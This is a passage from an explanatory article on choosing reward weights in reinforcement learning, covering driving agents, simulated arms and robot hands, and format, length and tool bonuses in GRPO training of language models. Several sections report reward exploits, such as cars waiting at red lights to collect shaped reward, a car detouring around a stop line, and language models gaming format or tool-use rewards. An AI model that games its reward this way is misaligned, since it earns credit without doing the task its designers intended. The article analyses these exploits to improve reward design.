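These nine also include the racing game, and the comparison is rough for the others. The human figures omit unreported minor collisions and average over all kinds of road, whereas the crowd task uses a 40-metre map full of pedestrians. But such differences would have to be very large to account for a factor of 2,000.

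Knox and colleagues also suggest stating every reward in money, so that a designer can take some of the constants from outside sources. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel brings a net benefit of $1, a penalty of that size puts the indifference point at one fatal collision per 11.6 million km.

### A car that will not move

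With a penalty of 10 million, the car may never learn to drive. Early in training, a car that crashes once per kilometre earns 10 points for the distance and loses 10 million for the crash, so it scores higher by staying parked. A parked car gets no practice, so its driving never improves enough to make the risk worthwhile. The agents in the invisible-path game stopped exploring for a similar reason, though their penalty was far smaller.

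*DriveMind* (2025) describes some baseline agents whose only feedback was a penalty for collisions. Those trained with PPO settled on speeds near zero. With no reward for progress, parking is the best policy, so more training would not change this. Another baseline also had rewards for smooth driving, but its large safety penalties often made it too cautious.

Knox and colleagues accept that large penalties can stop a car from learning. One of the two remedies they suggest is to start with a policy that already drives fairly well, so that the car's first attempts don't all end in collisions. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an imperfect driving policy to help a car escape slow traffic. In one version, the designers add 2 points to the reward for each action that this policy demonstrates.

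A bonus of this kind brings back the problems of shaping because it depends on the action and is not potential-based. It can give the learner more reward for copying the imperfect driver than for improving on it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns about methods that give a manoeuvre more reward when the demonstrator performs it than when the learner tries it. The difference can inflate the estimated value of the demonstrated actions and make training unstable. Designers can avoid this without changing the reward function by training the first policy to imitate the demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts.

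The other suggestion is to start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. At 10 points per kilometre, a car that crashes once per kilometre gains from driving only if the penalty is below 10. Once the car averages 35 km between collisions, the penalty can rise to nearly 350. A designer could keep it slightly below the points the car currently earns between collisions, until the penalty reaches 10 million. The low early penalties are a temporary form of shaping, and once the penalty reaches its full value, the best policy is again the one for the intended reward.

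Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but did not test it. The last stages would probably be the hardest, because a car that rarely crashes provides little new evidence about collisions, as in the rare-crash example at the start. The car would also have to learn value estimates from rewards that range from a few points to minus 10 million.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Designers may find it easier to say how many collisions they would tolerate than how many points a collision should cost. They can then ask for the policy with the highest task return J₀(π) among those with N(π) ≤ d, where N(π) is the expected number of collisions per trip and d is the limit. A common method is to replace the fixed penalty with a number λ (lambda), called a Lagrange multiplier, which the training program adjusts. The agent maximises

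J₀(π) − λ·(N(π) − d)

After each batch of trips, the program adds η·(measured collision rate − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and resets λ to zero if it becomes negative. The penalty rises when the car crashes more often than the limit d and falls when it crashes less often. Between updates, λd is the same for every policy, so the agent faces an ordinary collision penalty of λ.

Suppose a car can drive a 10 km route in three styles:

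| Style | Task return per trip | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Medium | 95 | 1 in 10,000 trips |
| Slow | 80 | 1 in 100,000 trips |

The best style changes from fast to medium at a penalty of about 5,600 and from medium to slow at about 167,000, according to the formula for switching values. A designer who tried penalties of 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 would get the medium style every time and might conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

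Suppose the designer sets a limit of one collision per 200,000 km, or one per 20,000 trips. The medium style breaks this limit, so λ rises to about 167,000, where the medium and slow styles are equally good. Driving 44% of trips in the medium style and 56% in the slow style meets the limit exactly, with an average task return of 86.7. Training may swing back and forth between the two styles, and if the designer saves the policy while it drives in the medium style, it will break the limit. If the collision risk on every trip must stay within the limit, the designer has to use the slow style.

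This method resembles raising the penalty by hand, except that the measured collision rate sets the schedule and the final penalty is whatever it takes to meet the limit. The designer still has to choose the limit, but a regulator or a passenger can understand and dispute "one collision per 200,000 km". The designer can also set separate limits for pedestrians, vehicles and red lights. That would partly answer a complaint in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that adding several aims into one number hides trade-offs that real vehicles must handle separately.

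Under a limit, a car earns no extra reward for being safer than the limit requires, whereas a fixed collision penalty rewards every further reduction in collisions. If the car can't meet the limit while driving, λ keeps rising until the car parks. Very low limits are also hard to enforce. With a true rate of one collision per million kilometres, about 90% of batches of 100,000 km contain no collision, and each of those batches lowers λ. The program has to average over many millions of kilometres, or the designer has to limit something more frequent, such as near misses.

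### Paying for progress alone

Heavy shaping remained common after the review. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that it still improves performance in practice, but that a car rewarded for both safety and staying near the lane centre can get stuck behind slow traffic.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared a shaped reward with a much simpler one in CARLA. The shaped reward comes from Roach, a popular earlier system, and gives the car points at every step for matching the speed, position and heading set by hand-written rules. The simple reward gives 1 point for each 1% of the route completed, or 100 in total. Speeding, discomfort and similar faults reduce the points for progress, and a collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 further point.

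They trained both with PPO and varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of time steps the algorithm uses for each update. The results are driving scores, calculated as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. Each score is an average over five training runs, reported with its standard deviation.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
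|---|---|---|
| Shaped (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple (CaRL) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

A team that tested only the standard mini-batch size of 256 would have kept the shaped reward. As in the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, the better reward function depended on the algorithm's settings. The two best scores, 38 and 34, are close for five runs of each. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that training with it can use larger mini-batches, which let many simulators run in parallel. With a mini-batch of 16,384 and 300 million time steps, 30 times as many as before, the score reached 64. A hand-written planner that receives advance information about the test scenarios scored 73.

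Jaeger and colleagues found that the car stayed still on many routes when trained with the shaped reward and the larger mini-batch, because it could collect the rewards for position and heading without driving. Even with the standard mini-batch size, some cars learned to wait at green lights. The rules set the desired speed at a red light to zero, so a car stopped there receives the full speed reward with no risk of a collision. Early in training, cars sat through the short green phase to collect more of this reward during the next red light. Most later drove through green lights but still slowed down as they approached them.

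The simple reward doesn't pass the preference test either, because a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points and a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that it wouldn't discourage a beginner from driving. On their 1 km training routes, driving and staying parked earn the same reward when the car has one collision per 10 metres.

Crashing also ends the episode, so the car loses the rewards it would have earned on the rest of the route. With the γ of 0.99 used in training, ten steps a second and the final car's average speed of 16.4 km/h, those rewards are worth about 4.6 points when most of the route remains. Together with the penalty, the loss is about equal to the reward for 56 metres of progress. That loss would be far too small a deterrent for a car on a real road, but it was enough to train a car that hit other vehicles at roughly a seventh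 of Roach's rate, although that car also had 30 times as much training data.

Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward for nuPlan, a second simulator, which replays 15-second scenes from real traffic. A car that finished its route early had nothing left to lose, and cars trained this way drove aggressively. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for progress to 40 points and paid up to 60 for surviving the scene. A car that stood still throughout would now get 60 points, while one that crashed halfway would get about 50, so this version passes the preference test. It still accepts a collision every 0.76 routes. (The test is somewhat artificial here because the scenes begin with the car already moving.)

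Simple rewards did not always perform best. On nuPlan, a weighted sum that copied the benchmark's scoring formula, combined with twice as much training data, raised the score in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1. In early experiments on CARLA, the same kind of reward made the car drive worse, because the car could earn most of the reward terms by not driving.

### One policy for many penalties

A designer can also train a single policy for a range of penalties. Gigaflow, a 2025 system in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, randomly draws the weights of its reward terms and gives them to the policy as inputs. The policy learns to drive recklessly when the collision weight is low and carefully when it is high.

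In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. Each car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. A car loses C·(1 + 0.1v) points for a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. Most other terms, including those for red lights and comfort, also have random weights. They report that changing the weights produced the intended variety of driving styles.

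After training, the designer can run the network at several values of the collision penalty C, count the collisions at each, and keep the value that meets a chosen limit, without retraining. This works only within the range of values used in training, and the network may have learned to drive better at some values than at others.

Training for so many penalties may take more data. Jaeger and colleagues say that their best model scored 93.1 on nuPlan after training on a billion samples, while Gigaflow needed a trillion to score 93.8. The two used similar amounts of computing because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

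Even the strictest setting in the Tartu system is lenient when judged by its indifference point. At C = 1 and 10 metres per second, a collision loses the car 2 points, which it regains by reaching eight waypoints, or driving 400 metres in 40 seconds. Yet cars trained with Gigaflow, on which Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. A lenient reward function can therefore produce very safe driving, as long as the car can avoid collisions without giving up much progress. The indifference point shows how much risk would be worth taking under the reward function if avoiding collisions meant giving up more progress, but only test drives show how often the trained car crashes.

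For the tests in CARLA, Sisask and colleagues set the penalty weights to their maximum. Their better model had about as few collisions as Gigaflow, but its driving score on the standard test routes was 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Red-light violations were one of the main reasons for the low score. They inspected 110 of these violations and found that about 84% came from a difference in definitions. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the intersection, even if the car has already crossed the stop line. The training program penalised only contact with a red stop line.

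In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line in the oncoming lane, where the training program did not register a violation. A higher penalty for red lights would only have made this detour more attractive. A limit on violations would have failed too, because the program would have counted none.

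## Success bonuses for simulated arms and robot hands

A robot that has to press a button or turn an object usually gets a bonus when it succeeds, plus small rewards or penalties at every step for distance, effort or grip. The effect of the bonus depends on these other terms, just as whether a collision penalty deters a car depends on how many points the car earns by driving.

### An arm that presses buttons

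Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Simulations like this let designers try out an interface before they test it on people. The reward at each step is

w_bonus × bonus − w_distance × distance − w_effort × effort

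The bonus is 1 if the arm reaches a goal state and 0 otherwise. In the sweeps of the bonus weight, the distance term is (1 − e^(−10d))/10, where d is the distance in metres from the fingertip to the target. The distance term therefore never exceeds 0.1. The effort term discourages strenuous or jerky movement.

In the choice-reaction task, a display shows one of four colours and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. A correct press earns the bonus once and brings up the next colour. Each episode has ten trials. In the tracking task, the agent follows a moving sphere for ten seconds and earns the bonus at every step its fingertip is inside the sphere.

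| Task | Bonus weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice reaction, no effort term | 0 | Under 25% success, over 3 seconds per trial |
| | 0.25 | Low success: the finger approaches the button but rarely presses it |
| | 0.5 | 100% success, short completion times |
| | 8 | 100% success, training settles after 12 million steps |
| | 50 | 100% success, training settles after 17 million steps |
| | 100 | 100% success, training settles after 24 million steps |
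| Tracking | 0 | Stays close to the sphere but trembles |
| | 0.125 to 1 | Good tracking |
| | 8 | Worse than with no bonus |

(The 3 seconds follow from the scoring, which counts a failed trial as four seconds. The 12 million steps may not be comparable with the other two figures, because the run number that Selder and colleagues give for it belongs to an agent trained without the distance term.)

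In the choice-reaction task, raising the bonus weight from 0.25 to 0.5 made a large difference, but raising it further affected little except training time. The best policy may change between those two weights. After a correct press, the agent loses points for distance while its finger travels to the next button. If the finger rests on the button without pressing it, the agent loses almost nothing until the four seconds run out. Suppose each journey takes half a second, or ten steps, and loses 0.4 points in total. With γ = 0.99, pressing every button then beats pressing none only if the bonus is above about 0.32. Without discounting, any positive bonus would be enough, because both policies make the same ten journeys. The journey figures are invented, but they show how the best policy could change between the two weights that Selder and colleagues tried.

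In tracking, an agent that acts 20 times a second can collect the bonus 200 times in an episode. A weight of 8 is worth up to 1,600 points, compared with 80 for ten correct presses. Selder and colleagues suspect that this accumulation is why smaller weights worked better. But agents that received only the bonus, with no distance or effort term, also followed the sphere accurately, so a bonus that outweighs the distance term isn't necessarily harmful. The size of the rewards may instead have made learning harder. Multiplying every term of a successful reward function by 16, so that a bonus weight of 0.5 becomes 8, would test this because it makes the rewards larger without changing the best policy.

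### How effort changes the answer

Selder and colleagues tried four effort models. DC penalises strong muscle signals. CTC also penalises rapid changes in joint torque, and JAC penalises joint acceleration instead. EJK combines muscle signals, jerk and mechanical work.

In the choice-reaction task, bonus weights of 0.5 and 8 still gave high success with three of the four models at a weight of 1. Neither worked reliably with CTC, the fourth model. At 0.5 the agent touched the buttons from the side before it managed to press them, and at 8 its success rate fell. An arm that barely moves gets little practice, like the parked car, and the larger bonus did not make up for the effort penalty.

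The effort weight had a clearer effect. Selder and colleagues fixed the bonus weight at 8 and the distance weight at 1, and varied the effort weight from 0.05 to 20. Success began to fall at weights of 2 or more, depending on the model. Above 10, agents with JAC, CTC or EJK either failed completely or pressed only the nearest button. Agents with DC tolerated the widest range of weights. The four models measure different physical quantities, so giving each a weight of 1 doesn't make them equally strong.

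The distance term has the same problem. Selder and colleagues compared the exponential formula with the distance d and its square. The table shows how much each penalty, at a weight of 1, shrinks when the finger moves closer.

| Movement | Plain | Squared | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 cm to 40 cm away | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| From 5 cm away to the target | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.039 |

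The exponential version gives the agent almost no reason to move when it is far from the target, so even a modest effort penalty can outweigh it. This fits the results for JAC and CTC, which did better with the plain and squared distances. The squared version gives only a weak incentive close to the target, and among the successful agents, those trained with it took considerably longer to press the buttons.

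Without an effort term, varying the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 had little effect on success. Selder and colleagues therefore recommend starting with only a distance term and a bonus, and adding an effort term if the arm trembles. They advise raising a one-time bonus if the arm reaches the target but doesn't finish the task, and keeping a bonus small if the agent can earn it at every step.

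Selder and colleagues tried this advice on two further tasks. For typing on a keyboard, they used a one-time bonus of 30, and the agent reached an error rate below 10% after 2 million steps. An earlier method had needed 5 million steps and two-stage training. For parking a toy car with a joystick, they used a bonus of 1 per step, and the agent succeeded in every episode, compared with 40% of episodes without the bonus and none without the distance terms. These tests confirm that both the bonus and the distance terms are useful, but they provide little evidence about how precisely a designer has to choose the bonus weight, because the researchers didn't vary it.

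### A bonus that a language model can scale

A fixed bonus is harder to choose when the other terms keep changing, as they do when a language model writes the reward function. In *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a four-fingered robot hand must rotate an object without dropping it. Each small rotation counts as a success and sets a new target. An episode lasts up to 600 steps, or 30 seconds, and ends early if the object slips too far out of position.

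Field and colleagues started from Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes several reward functions, a training program tests them, and the model revises the best one. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus B to whatever the model writes:

total reward = model's reward + B

Suppose the success bonus B is 10 points, and trying for the next rotation carries a 5% risk of dropping the object with 300 steps left. If the model's reward gives 0.1 points per step for a good grip, the attempt gains an average of 9.5 points from the bonus and loses 1.5 (0.05 × 300 × 0.1) from the risk of a drop, so it is worth making. If the model happens to set the grip reward at 10 points per step, the average loss is 150, and the agent does best to hold the object still even though the bonus hasn't changed.

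In Text2Touch, the function that the model writes instead takes B and a penalty P for ending early as inputs. Field and colleagues used code comments to instruct the model to add a scaled B and subtract a scaled P. The model can choose the two multipliers together with its other terms, and revise them based on how large each term was in training. It was not given the conditions that trigger B and P.

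They also changed the prompt to list every variable with its type, because the environment has more than 70 variables and the models often misnamed them or got their types wrong. For each combination of language model and prompt, they generated 100 reward functions using training runs of 150 million steps, then trained the best one five times for 8 billion steps. The table gives the best number of full rotations per episode, followed by the solve rate, which is the share of episodes with a task score above 1.

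| Language model | Scalable B and P, variable list | Scalable B and P only | Variable list only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.46, 84% | 0.10, 0% | 0.17, 0% | 0.17, 0% |
| o3-mini | 5.38, 28% | 0.17, 0% | 0.17, 0% | 0.18, 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48, 31% | 0.04, 0% | 0.10, 0% | 0.17, 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.41, 10% | 5.42, 10% | 0.02, 0% | 0.18, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08, 16% | 5.26, 16% | 0.16, 0% | 0.15, 0% |

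None of the five language models solved the task without a scalable bonus and penalty, across 1,000 reward functions in total. Adding the bonus and penalty let Llama and DeepSeek-R1 solve it even without the variable list, but the other three models also needed the list. A reward function written by human experts reached 4.92 rotations. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might well solve the task more often.

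The comparison is strong evidence that the change helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus's scale, because the new prompt also introduces a penalty that the old formula lacked and gives the model a success signal to use in its own reward terms. A researcher could isolate that effect by taking one successful reward function and varying only the multiplier on B.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 raised the success bonus's multiplier from 25 to 35 and set the penalty's multiplier to 0.01. In the next training run, the scaled bonus averaged 2.0, while the terms for the object's position and the fingers' contact averaged between 0.3 and 0.8. Even with a multiplier of 35, the bonus was only a few times larger than those two terms. DeepSeek-R1 also changed several other terms in that revision, so the example doesn't show that 35 worked better than 25.

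Field and colleagues then trained policies that use only touch and joint sensors to imitate the simulated agents, and ran three of them on a real hand. The three averaged 1.18 to 1.37 rotations per episode, while a policy from the experts' reward function averaged 0.99. The experts' function used 66 variables and the best ones written by language models used 5 to 12, and a shorter reward function also has fewer relative weights to get wrong.

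### Replacing the weight with a constraint

The training program can also adjust the relative scale itself. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) does this with a method called Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), which Lee and colleagues first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

They separate the task return J, which measures distance travelled or goals reached, from the heuristic return H, which comes from the designer's more detailed guidance. The usual approach is to maximise J + λH and search for a good λ. HEPO instead maximises J + H on the condition that

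J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a second policy that learns from the heuristic reward alone. The main policy π may use the guidance, but it has to do at least as well on the task as a policy that follows nothing else.

HEPO enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier, as in the collision limits for cars. Here the multiplier, α, raises the weight of the task reward, so π maximises (1 + α)J + H. Training goes as follows:

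1. Start with two policies, π and π_H, and with α = 0.
2. In each round, collect half of the episodes with π and half with π_H.
3. Estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour, separately for the task reward and the heuristic reward.
4. Update π with PPO, using 1 + α times the task advantage plus the heuristic advantage.
5. Update π_H using only the heuristic advantage. Both updates use all the episodes and correct for the fact that the other policy collected half of them.
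6. Estimate J(π) − J(π_H). If π is behind, raise α. If it is ahead, lower α, but never below zero.

The estimates in the last step are noisy, so Lee and colleagues take the median of the latest eight. The method needs no more episodes than ordinary PPO, but it requires training two policies.

To test sensitivity to λ, they multiplied the heuristic reward by a range of values in both HEPO and the weighted sum. They used three simulated tasks: Ant, in which a four-legged robot runs forward; FrankaCabinet, in which an arm opens a drawer; and AllegroHand, in which a hand turns an object to a target orientation. The weighted sum was sensitive to λ in all three, while HEPO performed well over a wide range. HEPO was also robust to changes in the starting value of α.

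The heuristic rewards in these tasks already include much of the task. In Ant, unless the robot falls, H is the reward for progress plus terms for posture, heading, effort and staying upright. J + λH therefore counts progress 1 + λ times and the other terms λ times, so however large λ gets, the other terms never weigh more relative to progress than they do in H alone. A policy trained on H is therefore a high standard for π to meet, which probably helps HEPO.

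Across 29 tasks, a run with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a run with the heuristic reward alone, a result Lee and colleagues report as statistically significant. The weighted sum did slightly worse than the heuristic reward alone. Lee and colleagues set λ to 1 for every task because it worked best on the three test tasks, so tuning it separately for each task might have closed some of the gap. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, although it had worked well on the running humanoid. In these tests, the potential was the heuristic reward itself, including its effort penalties, and that reward may be a poor estimate of a state's value.

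Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for FrankaCabinet in a short time. Half of the students used HEPO while refining their rewards, and half used PPO. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve rewards. They scaled the scores so that PPO with the benchmark's original heuristic reward scored 1. The average of the middle half of runs was 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for PPO. HEPO did significantly better on nine of the twelve rewards.

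Some of those rewards had the right terms at the wrong scale. In one, the weight on the penalty for large actions was 1 instead of the original 7.5. Two others had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. PPO used only the students' rewards, while HEPO also used the true task reward. Lee and colleagues did not report results for a plain weighted sum of the two rewards in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraint and how much from the extra reward.

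### What HEPO leaves to choose

HEPO would not help in the coin game if H were 2 points per coin. A robot trained only on coins collects all five and has no reason to go to the exit, so its task return is at most 2. Route C also collects all five coins and has a task return of 2, so it meets the condition. With α = 0, HEPO then maximises J + H, which is 12 for C and 10 for the direct route A, so it settles on the slow route, as the robot did with the ordinary bonus. If the bonus were 0.5 per coin, HEPO would choose A. When the heuristic policy is bad at the task, the condition is easy to meet, and the designer still has to choose the scale of H.

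Even when the condition binds, α takes time to correct a bad scale. With Lee and colleagues' update rule and step size of 0.01, α rises by roughly 0.01 per round while π stays behind. Doubling the weight of the task reward therefore takes about 100 rounds, and multiplying it by 100 takes about 10,000. If H is far too large at the start, it can dominate much of training.

The designer also has to write the task reward, decide which terms belong in H and set their weights. HEPO can change the balance between J and H, but not between effort and distance within H. In the student experiment, HEPO's average scores across the twelve rewards had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's, so HEPO still did better when the heuristic reward was better. Lee and colleagues do not prove that HEPO converges to the best policy for the task, and they note that the memory needed for two policies may make HEPO impractical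 for large language models.

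## Format and length bonuses in language-model training

Designers who train language models choose reward weights much as the designers of the robot arms did. The model writes an answer to a mathematics problem or a coding task, and a short program checks the answer and returns 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model is the policy, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). The model receives the reward only after it finishes the answer.

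Designers often add other terms to the reward. A format bonus rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its final answer between the right markers, so that the checking program can find them. A length bonus rewards short answers, which take less compute to produce. A tool reward adds to or subtracts from the total when the model uses a search engine or an image cropper. Designers set each term's constant by hand, but under one widely used training algorithm the size of that constant sometimes has no effect.

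### Comparing answers to the same question

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, typically between 4 and 16, and the reward function scores them. GRPO then calculates the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how well the model does on average, whereas GRPO uses the other answers in the group, which takes less computation.

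If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes this as a failure of GRPO on groups where every answer is wrong. With a format bonus, the model can still learn from such a group, but only about the format.

### Two groups of eight

Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers and two of them earn a format bonus of b. The mean reward is b/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433b, so each formatted answer has an advantage of

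(b − b/4) / 0.433b = 1.73

The b cancels, so a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 1. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root. The advantage is then 1.62, and b still cancels.)

In a second group, two answers are correct but lack the format, two are wrong but have it, and four are wrong and unformatted. The size of the bonus now matters:

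| Answer | Advantage at b = 0.1 | At b = 0.5 | At b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unformatted | 1.72 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, formatted | −0.42 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, unformatted | −0.65 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is (1 + b)/4, where b is the bonus, and a wrong but formatted answer earns more than that if b is above 1/3. GRPO therefore discourages these answers when b is below 1/3 and encourages them when it is above.

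If c of the eight answers are correct but unformatted and f are wrong but formatted, the threshold is c/(8 − f). In the example, it would be 1/6 if only one answer were correct and 2/3 if four were. A bonus of 0.25 would therefore encourage wrong, formatted answers on a hard question with one correct answer, but discourage them on an easier one with four.

None of this changes the best policy for questions the model can solve. An answer that is both correct and formatted earns 1 + b, the highest possible reward for any positive b. But the bonus does affect which answers the model learns to give during training, and whether it reaches the best policy.

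### When correct answers are rare

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. Across 100 such problems, with one group each, about eight groups contain a correct answer, usually just one, with an advantage of about 2.65. If two answers in each of the other 92 groups have the right format, those 184 answers get an advantage of 1.73 each. The total advantage for format is then about 15 times the total for correctness, whatever the size of the bonus.

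*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the training objective. If a wrong but formatted answer earns more than an unformatted one, the model tends to exploit the format reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

A yes-or-no format bonus stops affecting the advantages once all eight answers in a group have the format. A graded bonus may never stop affecting them, because the answers can keep earning slightly different amounts. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if eight wrong answers earn between 0.080 and 0.081 for citing their sources, the differences become as large as if the rewards had ranged from 0 to 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division also amplifies noise when the rewards in a group hardly vary.

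*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a severe case in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed after receiving small prediction rewards at every step. Each reward was λ times the change in a potential, which is the potential-based form with γ = 1. But the algorithm compared each step's reward with those of up to 200 other steps in the group without first summing the rewards over an episode, so the changes in potential didn't cancel as they do in a return. In groups where every attempt failed, λ cancelled out of the advantages, and some steps had advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9 even though λ was on the order of 0.1.

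### A format bonus for search agents

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, varied a format bonus directly. Their models answer factual questions by writing search queries between special markers and reading the results. A query without the markers never reaches the search engine, so the format is part of the task. The reward is:

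| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

This is the same as giving 1 − λ for correctness and λ for format. Jin and colleagues tried λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are equivalent to format bonuses of 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4 when correctness is worth 1 point. At the two largest settings, a wrong but formatted answer gets a higher reward than a correct but unformatted one.

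Larger values of λ made training converge faster on a 7-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO. A small λ was ineffective, but a very large one made the model worse at the task, which Jin and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the format. They chose 0.4 for this size and 0.2 for the 3-billion and 14-billion models. The next table gives the average accuracy on seven sets of questions, without and with the bonus. "Base" models have only learned to continue text, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.

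| Size and algorithm | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3% → 38.9% | 32.5% → 33.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2% → 38.2% | 33.6% → 31.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1% → 43.4% | 38.5% → 37.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0% → 42.0% | 39.6% → 37.8% |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9% → 45.9% | 43.3% → 45.6% |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2% → 49.1% | 44.6% → 47.1% |

Jin and colleagues say the bonus consistently improves performance, particularly for base models. Accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons using base models but in only three of the six using instruct models, which were probably better at following the format to begin with. These results support the claim about base models better than the claim of consistent improvement. The comparisons also favour the models with the bonus because Jin and colleagues chose the best of four values of λ for each model size.

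They also tested giving an extra 0.1 points for a wrong answer if the model's searches had found a passage containing the right answer. Accuracy fell from 38.9% to 34.0% for the 3B base model with PPO, and changed by 1.5 percentage points or less in the other three comparisons. Only wrong answers earn this bonus, so a model that has found the right passage gains less by answering correctly. With λ = 0.2, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.7 points.

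### A bonus for short answers

A length bonus conflicts with correctness more directly, because hard problems often need long answers. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered but began to fall again after about 400 steps.

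On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems, GRPO with this reward lowered accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1% for the 1.5B model, from 55.4% to 50.2% for a 7B model, and from 63.7% to 54.6% for a 4B model. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The bonus may not explain the whole drop on AIME, because training also cut answers off at 8,000 tokens but the tests allowed 32,000.

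Liu, Dong and colleagues then reduced the length bonus for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, but at 0.25, answers to AIME problems became clearly longer. The researchers attribute this to the length reward being so much easier to earn that only a large difference in weights makes up for it.

The switching values suggest another explanation. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it keeps within the length limit and q if it doesn't. With a length bonus of w, a short answer earns p + w on average and a long one earns q, so the short answer earns more when w is above q − p. If extra length raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, the switching value is 0.3. The short answer then still earns more if w is reduced from 1 to 0.5, but the long one earns more if w is reduced to 0.25.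 At w = 1, the short answer never earns less on average, even on a problem the model can solve only at length. Measuring p and q for each problem would show how much of the result this explains.

GRPO can also affect length when the reward has no length term. It divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer during training.

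### Rewards for using tools

Tool rewards have led models to use tools both too little and too much. *S1-VL* (2026), a model that answers scientific questions about images, originally received a full tool score when it made no tool calls, and it learned never to make any. Its designers changed the score to zero for no calls, full for one call and progressively less for two or more, and added a separate bonus for using any tool. After that, the model kept using tools. But one pointless call also earns the full tool score and the bonus, so the designers still need to check whether the calls improve the answers.

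*ParaVT* (2026) reports that a video-question model trained with GRPO went from 2.5 tool calls per answer to none within seven training steps. Penalizing the model for skipping tools kept it calling them, but its formatting stayed poor.

Models also overuse tools when nothing in the reward discourages it. A research agent in *Proof-of-Use* (2025), rewarded only for format and for its answer, tended to make too many calls once it had more tools. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), removing the penalties for unnecessary calls increased tool use only slightly on mathematics but sharply on factual questions.

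*TACO* (2026) compares two ways to reward a useful image crop. Both use estimates of how close the model is to the right answer before and after the crop. The first version rewarded the sum of the two estimates, which the model could raise by writing its answer early in its reasoning. The accuracy reward under this version climbed fastest at first but ended below that of plain GRPO. The second version rewarded only the increase between the two estimates. This removed the exploit, as it did with the bicycle, and the accuracy reward ended highest.

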